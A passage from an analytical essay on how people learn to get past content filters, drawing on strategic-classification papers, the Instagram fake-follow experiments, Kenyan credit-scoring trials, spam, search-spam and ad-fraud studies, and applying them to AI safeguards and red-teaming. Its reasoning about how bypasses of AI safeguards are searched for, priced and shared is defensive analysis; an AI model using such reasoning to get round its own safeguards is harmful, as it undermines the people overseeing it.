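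Many spam filters of the time were linear: they added up a weight for each feature and compared the total with a threshold. Lowd and Meek proved that against such a filter, the number of queries an actor needs grows only polynomially with the number of features, which keeps the search manageable. If the features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word is present, and every change counts equally, the actor can find an item that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Other filters can be far harder to search. If only two items pass and the actor already has the one that suits it less, finding the other takes luck or an exponentially long search.

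They then trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and ran 1,000 simulated searches for each combination of filter and word list. The median search took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the combination, and the longest took almost 6.5 million. More than half of the disguises needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum. These figures exclude searches that never got started, which were 16% of those against one filter and 28% against the other. A red team that makes 10,000 attempts has therefore searched about as much as one methodical spammer would in the easiest cases.

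That comparison assumes that the spammer can check every query for free and that the filter never changes. At 50 cents an attempt, 9,000 queries would cost $4,500, which would be worthwhile only if the result worked for more than fifteen $300 videos. However, Lowd and Meek designed their algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they expected that someone who knew the field could succeed with far fewer queries. Their proofs don't extend to the neural networks that now do much of the filtering.

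Most actors are less methodical and go by a rough impression of what gets through. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) warns that this can also mislead an operator who keeps the filter secret. The operator doesn't know what people believe about the filter, and a design that assumes they have guessed correctly may work poorly.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) calculates how many more mistakes an operator can make by keeping its filter secret. In its model, actors respond to a weighted average of past filters, like applicants who study earlier years' admission scores. In the worst case, the operator makes 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as it would with a published filter, where γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when actors have longer memories. With γ = 0.9, that is ten times as many. In other cases, the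 multiplier is the number of different items that people can alter to look the same. The extra mistakes arise because people adapt to filters that are no longer in use, which makes their behaviour harder to predict. But the result assumes that some filter would make no mistakes if everyone responded to it correctly. No such filter exists where harmless and harmful items overlap, so the result is weak evidence that a platform should publish its thresholds.

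An operator can also reveal part of how its filter works. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that this can make the filter more accurate if the information helps people with acceptable items pass but isn't enough to help the rest. YouTube gives a reason for each strike, which might work this way, though it presumably helps both groups to some extent.

*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that an operator sees only how people behave under the current filter and can't always infer how they would have behaved under another. A developer who changes a safeguard after red-teaming has the same problem, because the recorded attempts were responses to the old version.

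### Stable and optimal filters

Operators usually deal with manipulation by retraining the filter on recent data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies where this leads when the filter influences what people submit. If each possible filter were put into use and tested on the items people then submitted, the optimal filter would have the lowest average error. A stable filter only needs to have a lower average error than other filters on the items people submit while it is in use, so retraining on those items gives the same filter back.

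The following example adapts one of theirs. A filter relies on a single sign, such as a newly opened account. At first, 70% of items with the sign are spam, and 30% of items without it. Then spammers react. For every 10 points by which the filter's estimate for the sign exceeds 50%, the true share of spam among those items falls by 5 points. (Items without the sign mirror this.)

An estimate of 70% therefore pushes the true share down to 60%. When the operator retrains and lowers the estimate to 60%, spammers avoid the sign less, and the share rises to 65%. Later rounds give 62.5%, then 63.75%, and eventually settle at the stable filter, where the estimate and the share agree at about 63.3%. The optimal filter keeps its estimate at 60% even though the true share is then 65%, because spammers have less reason to avoid a sign that the filter gives less weight. The operator reached this filter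 in the second round but retrained again because its estimate looked wrong against the new data.

| Filter's estimate | True share after people react | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (ignores the sign) | 70% | 0.250 |
| 70% (original) | 60% | 0.250 |
| 63.3% (stable) | 63.3% | 0.232 |
| 60% (optimal) | 65% | 0.230 |

The original filter ends up no better than one that ignores the sign. The stable filter is nearly as good as the optimal one here, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable filters can be far from optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other. So an operator whose filter has stopped changing can't conclude that the filter is good.

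Retraining may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it settles if the error measure is well behaved and people react mildly enough to changes in the filter. If the true share in the example fell by more than 10 points for every 10, each round would overshoot by more than the last.

The framework doesn't specify what the actors know, but it requires that the same filter always produce the same mix of items, whenever the operator uses it. This condition fails if actors accumulate methods, because an operator who brings back a filter after two years will face people who have learned things in the meantime. The framework therefore describes how actors react to a filter, but not how they improve over time.

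### Rivals for the same audience

Most of these models also ignore how actors affect each other. *Strategic Classification With Externalities* (2024) is an exception. In its model, one person's manipulation can raise the cost or risk for everyone else. On a content platform, the most obvious such effect is competition for viewers.

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models producers who want as many recommendations as possible at the lowest production cost. When audiences have different tastes, producers may specialise in different content. A crowded niche gives people a reason to try something new, which bears on the dispute over whether many independent actors all try the same things.

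Generative AI may have the opposite effect, because creators who all rely on one model may well produce more similar content, even as the number of attempts rises. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models a platform that pays for content above a certain value, where all creators have access to the same AI model. No creator ends up strictly preferring to work by hand, and the mix of content is always distorted unless the AI model is perfectly trained. Both papers concern what platforms recommend or pay for, so they bear on the variety of attempts but not on how many get past a filter.

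### How a bypass spreads

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) describes online attacks as business propositions that people repeat and copy if they are profitable and abandon if they aren't. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* adds that attacks on millions of people are hard to hide, so both defenders and potential competitors notice them. The more a bypass earns, the sooner others copy it and the operator notices it.

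In the video example, an imitator who has watched a method work doesn't have to spend $900 to find out whether any method works. But successes are much easier to see than failures, so newcomers will tend to overestimate p. They decide whether to enter based on what they expect to earn, so more of them can enter than real earnings would justify. Tutorials add to this, because course sellers like Xiaonan get paid whether or not their students earn anything and so have a reason to keep recruiting.

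Sellers of tools and services go further, because their customers don't need the skill. To study why new attacks come into wide use, Allodi (2018) infiltrated a leading Russian cybercrime market where members could buy a full range of attack services. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* suggests that specialists who sell such services probably capture much of the value. In the video example, a seller who spends $4,500 on a 9,000-query search and sells the result to 300 people at $20 each takes in $6,000, and any buyer who gets one extra video through earns back the fee many times over.

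In that case only one person in 301 searched for a bypass, and the other 300 paid for it and reused it. This partly supports both sides of the dispute about the crowd, since most members add nothing to the search but together they pay a specialist to do it. Once the operator closes the bypass, all 300 customers need a new one, so the seller has a good reason to look for it.

AI is lowering the price of such services. According to netwars' *The Sutton effect*, criminals can get language models tuned for scams and deepfakes for as little as $30 a month. The column also cites a study by Collier, Hughes and Thomas, who found that vibe coding (having AI write software from plain descriptions) had so far changed the cybercrime business little. The columnist suggests this may be because low-skilled cybercrime was already highly automated.

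### Why most possible attacks never happen

Florêncio and Herley's main argument is a serious objection to the idea that a crowd of attackers will find every weakness. If attackers exploited every weakness, nearly everyone would be a victim, because most people ignore most security advice. In one survey the paper cites, 90% used the same password for several accounts. Yet fewer than 5% of users have an account hijacked in a given year.

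Their explanation is that a mass attack has to be profitable on average across everyone it targets. In their example, 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as a password, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attack then opens one account in a million. If 100 criminals have the same idea, they all open the same account and have to share the money in it. If the account holds $100, each criminal gets an average of $1 per million people attacked. The careless customers are safe because there are too few of them to make the attack worthwhile.

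Cheap AI doesn't necessarily make such an attack profitable. If it could research each person for a hundredth of a cent, researching a million people would cost $100. A criminal working alone who took in $100 would break even, but if a hundred criminals each did the same research and split that $100, each would lose $99.

Bank customers have many different weaknesses, and an attacker has to find out who has which. Everyone who uploads to a platform, however, faces the same filter, so a bypass that works for one person will often work for others, and they can all share the work of finding it. This removes much of the protection that Florêncio and Herley describe.

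Other parts of their argument apply quite well to filters. They point out that attackers ignore a method when an easier one pays as much, and much AI slop earns money without breaking any rule. Several people who find the same bypass have to share the audience, as the makers of dancing-pet videos do. Someone who gets past the filter may still not get paid. Banks stop a good deal of fraud after a thief has the password, and *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* argues that getting money out of stolen accounts is much harder than stealing the passwords.

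A platform can use deferred enforcement in the same way, undoing or penalising an upload after it has passed. If it cancels the payment for 80% of the bad videos that get through, the average value of a pass drops from $300 to $60, and the break-even rate for the 50-cent video rises from 0.17% to 0.83%, even if the filter doesn't improve.

### People who don't need an average profit

The argument is weaker where a single success is worth a great deal. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, putting effort into individual targets pays only if a few are worth far more than the rest and the attacker can tell which. A bank's payment system meets both conditions. An AI model that can answer a dangerous question might too, because everyone knows where it is and what it may be able to do. If an answer is worth $1 million to someone and each attempt costs 50 cents,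 the break-even pass rate is one in two million.

Florêncio and Herley also exclude attackers who act from revenge, curiosity or a desire for fame, and those who value a target beyond its monetary worth. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* notes that such people have often succeeded once they get in, so the difficulty of turning access into money doesn't protect anyone from them. Someone who tries to defeat an AI safeguard for fun may regard the attempts as a benefit. If so, c is negative and the entry condition holds at any pass rate.

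These exceptions probably matter more for AI safeguards than for video filters. Since AI developers don't pay for bypasses, a larger share of the people who try will have motives other than money. There may be few of them, but a falling average return gives them no reason to stop.

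## Experiments on live platforms and with paid participants

The economic models assume that actors notice what a filter does and respond sensibly. An operator can test this by changing the feedback that some actors get and comparing their behavior with that of actors whose feedback stays the same. *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment of this kind, which researchers from the University of California, San Diego and Facebook, which owns Instagram, ran in 2017 on businesses that sold fake popularity to Instagram users. The study is probably the closest thing to a controlled test of whether actors learn to get past a filter.

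### Three businesses and a daily limit

Customers give these businesses the passwords to their Instagram accounts, and the businesses use those accounts to follow people and like posts. Some businesses target strangers, hoping the strangers will follow the customer back. Others make their customers' accounts follow one another and like one another's posts. Both practices break Instagram's terms of use.

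The team studied five businesses but experimented on only three. They counted Instalex and Instazood, two franchises of one parent company, as a single business because they couldn't tell their traffic apart. They left out Followersgratis because Instagram's systems already kept it small. The remaining three had about 1.1 million customers over 90 days and took in an estimated $1.4 million a month, mostly from people who had paid before.

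Instagram didn't want to close the customers' accounts, because the customers also used them normally. The experiment's filter therefore limited how many follows or likes an account could make or receive in a day, and it covered only traffic from the few computer networks that the businesses used. On networks that ordinary people also used, the team set the limit at a level that only 1% of ordinary accounts exceeded, which capped false positives at about 1%. On networks that carried only the businesses' traffic, the team set it low enough to affect roughly three quarters of the accounts. The team kept the limits constant throughout each phase. Only a handful of legitimate users complained.

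The team then split Instagram accounts into ten equal groups. For six weeks, Instagram blocked all actions above the limit in one group. In a second group, it let the extra follows through and removed them a day later, a form of deferred enforcement. It could not do this with likes. In a third group, the control, it did nothing about actions above the limit. Each business had customers in all three groups, so Instagram's interventions almost certainly caused any differences in how the business treated them.

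| | Instalex and Instazood | Boostgram | Hublaagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers over 90 days | 121,661 | 11,959 | 1,008,127 |
| Estimated monthly revenue | $195,000 to $224,000 | $299,000 | $881,000 to $901,000 |
| When Instagram blocked follows | Cut back at once | Cut back at once | Cut back at once |
| When Instagram blocked likes | No reaction in six weeks | No reaction in six weeks | Cut back after about three weeks |
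| When Instagram removed follows a day later | No reaction | No reaction | No reaction |

When Instagram blocked follows, the businesses cut each affected account's follows to just under the limit and kept testing that limit. Hublaagram took longer to adapt when Instagram blocked likes, which were its main source of income. DeKoven and colleagues suggest that it may first have had to write software to detect the blocks.

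### What a visible block gives away

Suppose the limit is 100 follows a day. A business follows people from one customer's account until Instagram refuses, counts 100 successes, and now has a good estimate of the limit for its other customers on the same network. The test results in only one refused follow, so c in the entry condition is close to zero, and the business gets a clear answer every time. Software can do this unattended. The reactions were regular enough for the team to conclude that software was responsible, and they found openly available code for one of the services, which included block detection.

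A daily limit is about the easiest kind of filter to work out, because there is only one number to find and most attempts succeed. Someone who sees YouTube reject a video knows that something about it was wrong, but often not which detail. In Lowd and Meek's simulated searches against spam filters, the median search took at least 9,000 queries, even though each query got an immediate answer. Actors will therefore probably take longer to get past a content filter than these businesses took to find a daily limit.

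Delayed answers should slow a complicated search even more than a simple one. If each of those 9,000 queries had to wait a day for the previous result, the search would take almost 25 years. An actor with many accounts could run parts of the search in parallel, but would still lose most of the speed that makes automated probing worthwhile.

### Why nobody reacted to delayed removal

The team worried that the businesses had overlooked the delayed removals because only a tenth of customers were affected, so it ran a second phase on 90% of accounts with the same control group. Instagram removed follows a day late for about a week, and again none of the businesses reacted. When Instagram then switched to blocking, the businesses cut back as before.

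DeKoven and colleagues conclude that the businesses were apparently unaware of the removals. The businesses could have found out by looking at a customer's account the next day, so either they didn't look or they didn't mind. How they made their money gives some reason to suspect that they didn't mind.

Boostgram and the Instalex franchises followed strangers from their customers' accounts so that some would follow back. When the researchers signed up test accounts, 10% to 16% of the strangers did. Instagram's removal of the original follow a day later would presumably have left those follow-backs in place. The businesses also offered to undo the original follows themselves, so that the customer kept only the new followers, and unfollowing made up 17% to 25% of their actions. Instagram was therefore doing some of the unfollowing that they already offered. Hublaagram's customers did lose follows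 they had asked for, but Hublaagram gave follows away and charged for likes.

The experiment therefore shows quite clearly that deferral did not lead these businesses to adapt. It is weaker evidence that someone whose income depends on what the platform removes would not notice deferral. A video creator would notice a cancelled payment, but might not know which feature of which video had caused it.

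Deferral also has a downside for other users, because the fake follows stay in place for a day and the people who receive them get notifications. At the rates in the researchers' tests, every 100 fake follows would lead 10 to 16 real people to follow a paying customer before Instagram removed the fake ones. DeKoven and colleagues still count the two countermeasures as equally good for Instagram, because both eventually cut follows down to the limit. The delay is a minor nuisance with fake follows, but deferral is a much worse choice when most of the harm happens on the first day, as with a video that spreads quickly, or at the first reading, as with a dangerous answer from an AI model.

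### What happened over the following months

Instagram kept the second phase running for several more months, blocking likes and removing follows after a delay. All the businesses eventually moved their likes to other networks, where the limits didn't apply, so Instagram no longer blocked these likes. One business used an extensive set of proxies, intermediary computers that disguise where traffic comes from. DeKoven and colleagues see this evasion as the danger of a countermeasure that actors can so easily detect.

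By contrast, the Instalex franchises at some point moved their follows back to the original network, where Instagram was still removing them a day later. The franchises may not have noticed the removals, or the removals may have done them no harm. The move fits both explanations equally well.

The visible block did teach the businesses how to get around it, but having to do so repeatedly seems to have been more than Hublaagram, the largest of them, could sustain. After a few months it could no longer keep supplying likes that Instagram didn't block, and it listed all its services as "out of stock" and stopped taking payments. Nothing in the study suggests that deferral put anyone out of business. An operator who wants to keep detecting abuse for years therefore has good reason to prefer deferral, but repeated blocking may work better if the aim is to close a business.

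### Limits that Facebook's fake-like networks got around

Facebook had dealt with similar operators slightly earlier. *Measuring and Mitigating OAuth Access Token Abuse by Collusion Networks*, which Farooqi, Zaffar and colleagues first published in 2017, examines networks whose members received likes in return for letting the operator use their accounts to like other people's posts. *Fake Facebook 'like' networks exploited code flaw* (2017), a news report on the research, reports more than 50 websites, a million accounts and as many as 100 million fake likes in 2015 and 2016. Fortune (2017) reports at least a million accounts and at least 100 million fake likes. Farooqi (2021) mentions hundreds of millions of fake likes that went undetected in his doctoral dissertation, *A measurement-driven approach towards understanding and detecting abuse of third-party apps*.

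The networks worked through popular apps made by other companies. Voelker reports in *Fake 'Likes' and Targeting Collusion Networks*, a commentary on the study, that more than half of the top 100 such apps had the weakness the networks relied on. Facebook couldn't shut down apps with millions of legitimate users, and it also wanted to keep the networks' members because they were real people. It could instead restrict access tokens, the digital keys that let an app act on a user's behalf.

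Facebook and the researchers tried restrictions on these tokens that ranged from limiting the number of actions per day to cancelling every newly identified token each day. Voelker recounts that the networks adapted to all of them. Facebook then restricted traffic by the internet addresses it came from and the larger networks those addresses belong to, which stopped nearly all of the activity. Because Facebook tried these measures one after another, the results allow only a before-and-after comparison, which is weaker evidence than Instagram's comparison of simultaneous groups. Still, the difference between the two kinds of measure is so large that chance or a general decline in demand is unlikely to explain it.

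Restricting traffic by network thus worked on Facebook but lost its effectiveness on Instagram within months. The most likely reason is cost. Replacing a token was probably cheap, because members joined willingly and could supply another. New networks cost money, so operators would turn to them only when nothing cheaper worked and the income justified the expense. The Instagram businesses evidently reached that point. It is unclear whether the Facebook networks would have reached it too, given a few more months. The two studies also aren't fully independent. Nektarios Leontiadis of Facebook is an author of both, and Voelker is an author of the Instagram study.

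A developer assessing a new safeguard may do best to ask how difficult it is for attackers to change whatever the safeguard relies on. The Facebook operators needed no special insight into the token limits. They had a reason to keep trying, and they could manage each change they had to make.

### Ordinary people and a hidden scoring rule

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested what ordinary people, rather than professionals like the Instagram and Facebook operators, do when they have a reason to game an algorithm. Working with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi, the researchers recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones, mostly by approaching people in public places. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, such as the number of calls and texts they made, but not the content of those calls and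 texts.

The app imitated the lending apps that are common in Kenya, where 27% of adults had an outstanding loan of this kind at the time. These apps judge creditworthiness by how applicants use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people for matching a profile instead. In a typical week, a participant could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed they were a high earner.

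Some participants saw only the goal and the reward, while others also saw the scoring rule and a calculator that showed how much each change in behaviour would pay. The standard rule for income added about 0.6 cents for each outgoing call, subtracted 0.4 cents for each outgoing text and added a tiny amount for each incoming one.

People who didn't see the rule mostly changed their behavior in the wrong direction. On average, they made 6.6 fewer calls a week and sent 14.4 more texts, while those who saw it made 11.8 more calls and sent 15.7 fewer texts. At the standard rule's rates, and counting incoming texts, the first group's changes would have cost them about 9 cents a week and the second group's would have earned them about 13 cents, compared with an average payout of around $3.30. None of these changes is clearly distinguishable from zero, because people varied so much. *Alternative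 Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) interprets the data the same way and uses them to question the usual assumption in strategic classification models that everyone responds perfectly.

The effect on the app's accuracy is clearer. Björkegren and colleagues pooled the results for three profiles: high income, intelligence and heavy phone use. The standard rule's typical error was $4.00 when participants couldn't see the rule and $4.93 when they could, an increase of 23%. That is a substantial loss, given that the participants had only recently started using smartphones and mostly weren't very good at gaming the rule.

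The group that saw the rule is a reasonable stand-in for a population in which one person has worked out how a filter decides and told everyone else. People learn about real credit scores this way. The researchers found more than 50,000 websites and 3,000 YouTube videos containing the phrase "hack your credit score". Participants who didn't see the rule had no such tutorials, only a payment at the end of the week as feedback. A YouTube creator who loses the advertising money on a video and gets only a general reason is in a similar position, but can compare experiences with thousands of others. The Kenyan results suggest that without such help, many people who "try things" will learn very little.

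These studies don't isolate the effect of feedback. The Instagram businesses got a response to every action within moments, but they also had programmers and a steady income to protect. Any of these differences could explain why they found the limit so quickly while the Kenyan participants struggled. The Kenyan experiment also doesn't show how well people could have worked out a hidden rule given a year instead of a few weeks.

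### Using the costs of gaming to design a better rule

The researchers also built a second scoring rule that accounted for gaming, which required measuring how easily people could change each kind of behaviour. In some weeks they paid participants for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for every text sent. A payment of one cent per text produced about 24.5 extra texts a week, but the same payment for each person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. Texts are therefore a poor basis for a score, even if they distinguish high earners well when nobody has a reason to fake them.

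The new rule therefore gave outgoing texts about a quarter of their former weight. Its typical error was $3.80 when hidden and rose 13%, to $4.31, once participants could see it. That was still 13% lower than the standard rule's error when visible, and only 8% higher than the standard rule's error when hidden. Even a designer who plans to keep a rule secret could use this approach as insurance against a leak.

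Each of these percentages rests on only 216 to 252 person-weeks, where a person-week is one participant's behaviour over one week. The income rule was also very weak even when nobody gamed it. It explained only about 2% of the variation in people's incomes, so most of its error had nothing to do with manipulation. A good filter has more accuracy to lose, so the same amount of gaming might harm it more.

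Measuring the cost of every behaviour in this way takes months, so Björkegren and colleagues checked whether people could guess the costs instead. They asked 177 respondents, ranging from researchers with doctorates to online workers in the United States, how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for a given payment. The costs implied by these guesses had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs. The respondents expected more gaming than there was, but they had a good idea of which behaviours people would find easiest to change. A developer could run a survey like this cheaply before release, but it would cover only the signals that someone thought to ask about.

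The researchers estimated that participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th percentile. Yet participants who reported advanced technical skills found it only about 10% easier than the rest. Much of this gaming ability may just come from having spare time or cheap phone calls. Still, a developer who picks testers by their technical credentials could miss some of the people best placed to game the system.

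### How many people were really searching

The Instagram study involved over a million customers, but only three businesses decided how to respond. Hublaagram took three weeks to react to blocked likes, and all its customers in the affected group waited until it did. This matches the economic models in which one seller searches and many buyers reuse the result. The study is therefore a good test of how sellers respond to feedback, but it offers little evidence about what thousands of independent searchers would find.

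Three businesses are also too few to reveal anything rare. If one business in a hundred employs somebody who could find a particular, very difficult bypass, a sample of three would include such a business about 3% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 95% of the time. The Kenyan experiment had many more participants, but none could earn more than about $10 in a week from the scoring challenge, so they had little reason to spend a month looking for an ingenious trick. Even if one participant had found a very effective trick, it would hardly have shown up in averages over a few hundred person-weeks.

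The researchers in both experiments also knew beforehand what there was to find, a daily limit in one and the weights in a formula in the other, so they could hide it from one group and reveal it to another. They couldn't have done this with a weakness they didn't know their filter had. Discoveries of unknown weaknesses appear only in the records of filters that have faced large numbers of people for years.

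## Measurements of spam, search manipulation and advertising fraud

Email providers, search engines and advertising networks have for decades run filters against people who make a living by getting past them. Researchers, reporters and the operators themselves have measured how much gets through, what it earns and how quickly it comes back after a crackdown. These records cover many more people and much longer periods than the experiments on Instagram and in Nairobi, but they include only the bypasses that somebody noticed.

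### What a million spam emails earn

An email filter delivers a message to the inbox, sends it to the junk folder or rejects it. The provider rarely tells the sender which of these happened, so a spammer's main feedback is how many people buy. For years nobody outside the business knew that number, and no public data could confirm or refute the claim by Joshua Corman of IBM that spam from Storm, a network of hijacked computers (a botnet), was making "millions and millions of dollars every day".

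Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured it by monitoring about 1.5% of the spam that Storm sent over 26 days in spring 2008. The largest of the three campaigns they studied advertised a pharmacy and sent 347.6 million emails from 31,348 hijacked computers in 19 days. A blog post by Buytaert, also titled *Spamalytics*, gives the result as one sale per 12.5 million emails, which implies about 28 sales for the campaign. Buytaert puts a big spam network's revenue at more than $3.5 million a year, or about $9,600 a day, which is at most 1/200 of what Corman claimed. Scaling the 28 sales up to Storm's whole output gives about 100 sales a day, so the average sale was worth roughly $100.

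In the entry condition, V was about $100 and p was one in 12.5 million. A million emails brought in about $8, so a spammer who spent more than that on sending them would lose money. That is probably why Storm ran on other people's computers. p doesn't measure how well the filters worked, because it also reflects everyone who saw the email and ignored it. With only 28 sales, chance alone could have moved the count to between about 19 and 40, which would make a million emails worth between $5 and $12.

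*The Underground Economy of Spam* documents how some of the largest spammers traded with one another and exchanged ideas. Much of its data comes from the command servers of another botnet, Cutwail. So much of the spam in those years probably came from a small group who learned from each other, in the way that a million Instagram customers depended on a few sellers.

### The banks behind the pills

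When a filter blocks a spammer's email, the spammer can reword it or send it from other machines. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for something harder to replace. They followed spam from the link in the email to the purchase, and bought goods to see who took the payment. A few banks handled most of the payments, and one in Azerbaijan handled over 60% of the researchers' purchases.

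Banks that would take this business were presumably hard to find, so losing one hurt sellers more than losing a bypass. One seller later complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm". For customers in some countries, a couple of sales programmes got half of their payments through at best. If half of all payments fail, a million emails earn $4 instead of $8, even if the email filter doesn't improve. As in bank fraud, the payment stage stopped much of what earlier defences had missed.

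Some of the same researchers also tested how long a good filter stays effective. They bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers for about $5,000 and used them to train classifiers to recognise accounts with a common origin. Working with Twitter, they found that the classifiers had a precision of 99.9942% and a recall of 95%. The classifiers detected millions of accounts. Right after Twitter acted, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought were already suspended when they arrived, but two weeks later only 50% were.

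The sellers had evidently changed something, and since they didn't raise their prices, the change probably cost them little. A developer who reports 95% recall before release should expect a similar decline, because the figure describes the attempts people were making when the test data was collected, and they will have changed their methods since then.

Some phishing still gets past all the layers of filters that company email now passes through. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues analysed ten months of such messages at five companies. They had only the messages that recipients recognised and reported, so their sample would omit the ones that do the harm, which fool everyone who receives them.

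### Search results for "best headphones"

Search engines remove some pages outright but filter mostly through ranking, since few people look far beyond the first results. Site owners get unusually good feedback, because anyone can type in a query and see which pages rank highest, how they are written and where their own page stands. They can then imitate the top pages. Improving a page's rank is called search engine optimisation, or SEO. Much of it is legitimate, and by one estimate at least 80% of web pages use some.

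Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, followed this contest for a year. For each of 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", they collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They did this first in August 2022, then about every two weeks from late October until September 2023. Among other things, they counted affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader follows one and buys something.

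Only a small share of the product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of the search results did. Higher-ranked pages also had simpler and more repetitive text on average, but the differences were too small to predict any one page's rank. The team also ran the queries on ChatNoir, a basic search engine for research, which returned affiliate pages at much lower rates. Presumably nobody optimises pages for ChatNoir, so the gap suggests that site owners have learned what ranks well in commercial engines. The comparison is imperfect because ChatNoir searches its own fixed collection of 200 million popular pages. Affiliate links break no rules, and honest reviewers use them too.

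Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study, about one a month. Bevendorff and colleagues found that these updates helped, but only temporarily. They describe "repeated patterns of review spam entering and leaving the results" (quoted in Slashdot's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*). Because the updates came so close together and the study collected data every two weeks, it is hard to tell how long any single update would have kept working.

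The pattern resembles the endless back-and-forth in the simulation by Dalvi and colleagues. Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that search engines "seem to lose the cat-and-mouse game", which is a little harsher than their data support. Search Engine Roundtable's *Study* (2024) quotes the researchers as saying that affiliate spam in Google's results had fallen somewhat since the start of the experiment, while text quality declined in all three search engines. That looks more like a stalemate over spam, with a general decline in text quality that may have other causes.

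The blurred line between spam and ordinary content is part of the difficulty. Two of the researchers independently sorted the most frequent sites into seven classes, including authentic review sites, magazines, content farms and outright spam. They agreed on 76% of the sites, and many of their disagreements were about how to separate content farms from magazines or from spam. A classifier trained on such labels will have the same trouble. Since 2024, Google's spam policy has covered pages produced in bulk mainly to manipulate rankings, whether by a person or an AI. The rule therefore depends on the producer's purpose, which a ranking system can only infer.

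Stricter rules can also lead to legal cases over false positives when the sites that lose traffic are established businesses. Google's *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam* responds to a European Commission investigation of the company's anti-spam policy. ("Parasite SEO" refers to pages that exploit the good standing of the site that hosts them.) Google calls the investigation misguided and points out that a German court dismissed a similar claim.

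### Visitors who don't exist

Advertising has two problems: deceptive ads, which cheat viewers, and fake visits and clicks, which make advertisers pay to reach programs instead of people. Reviewing ads doesn't catch fake visits, because the ad may be honest. The filter has to classify the visits instead, and fraudsters learn whether they got past it mainly by whether they are paid.

*Using Co Visitation Networks* describes a filter used at Media6Degrees, a company that placed display ads for large brands. The filter removed suspicious visits from the company's records before they could distort its predictions about real customers. The paper cites an estimate by the measurement firm comScore that the non-human share of traffic rose from 6% in 2011 to 36% in 2012. If human visits stayed the same, non-human visits grew almost ninefold.

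The paper attributes much of this growth to automated auctions, which sell advertising space on a website while the page is loading. These auctions gave people an opportunity and a reason to sell fake visits. The entry condition predicts such growth when V rises, even if nobody has discovered a new weakness in a filter. The comScore figure may include harmless programs, such as those that search engines use to read the web, so it is at best an upper limit on fraud.

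### Google's answer to two expensive errors

Deceptive ads have to pass review. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes the system Google used to review ads from millions of advertisers and billions of the web pages those ads led to. It checked for counterfeit goods, false medical claims, phishing, malware and other abuses. The team considered both missed violations and false positives too harmful to accept more of one to reduce the other. They therefore automated only the clear cases and sent some of the rest to human experts.

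An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose 10,000 out of a million ads are bad. The models confidently block 7,100 ads, of which 100 are harmless, and confidently allow 970,000, of which 500 are bad. That leaves 22,900 uncertain ads, including 2,500 bad ones. If experts review all of these and are right 98% of the time, they miss 50 of the bad ads and block 408 of the harmless ones.

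| Treatment of the uncertain ads | Bad ads missed | Harmless ads blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Allow them all | 3,000 | 100 |
| Block them all | 500 | 20,500 |
| Let experts decide | 550 | 508 |

The experts remove most errors of both kinds, but this takes 22,900 human decisions for each new million ads.

Experts also did much of the adapting by labelling new kinds of bad ads, searching for cases the models had missed, and writing simple rules when a new tactic needed a fast response. The system saved a snapshot of each ad when an expert judged it, because the ad's content could change later. Sculley and colleagues report that a better training method raised recall by as much as 15% at the threshold for automatic blocking. But they rescaled their precision and recall graphs to hide the real values, which Google had good reason to keep from its adversaries. As a result, outsiders can see that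 the filter improved but not how good it was.

For its own use, Google measured prevalence, the share of what users see that breaks the rules. Google's *The fight against scam ads* explains that human raters reviewed a sample of advertised sites, weighted toward sites that appeared more often. The percentage of bad ads fell by more than half between 2010 and 2011, even though banned advertisers were opening new accounts faster than before. A filter can evidently let less harm through while facing more attempts, if most of the additional attempts are of kinds it already catches.

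Google's newest figures, from its *2025 Ads Safety Report*, are much larger but less informative. Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads, including 602 million for violations most closely associated with scams. It stopped over 99% of the 8.3 billion before anyone saw them, so up to 83 million ran before being removed. In a heading, Google claims that it blocked over 99% of all "policy-violating ads" before they ran. The figures don't support this claim because they leave out the bad ads that Google never caught. If it missed another billion, it stopped about 88% of bad ads before they ran.

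These counts also don't show whether abuse is rising or falling. EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers* reports that Google blocked 63% more ads in 2025 than in 2024. Account suspensions rose from 12.7 million in 2023 to 39.2 million in 2024, then fell to 24.9 million in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report*. Google credits its AI models, which it says cut wrongful suspensions by 80%. Better detection, more attempts or a policy of blocking ads without suspending the account could each explain part of the change. If Google is leaving more scammers' accounts active, a failed attempt now costs scammers less, which lowers their break-even pass rate.

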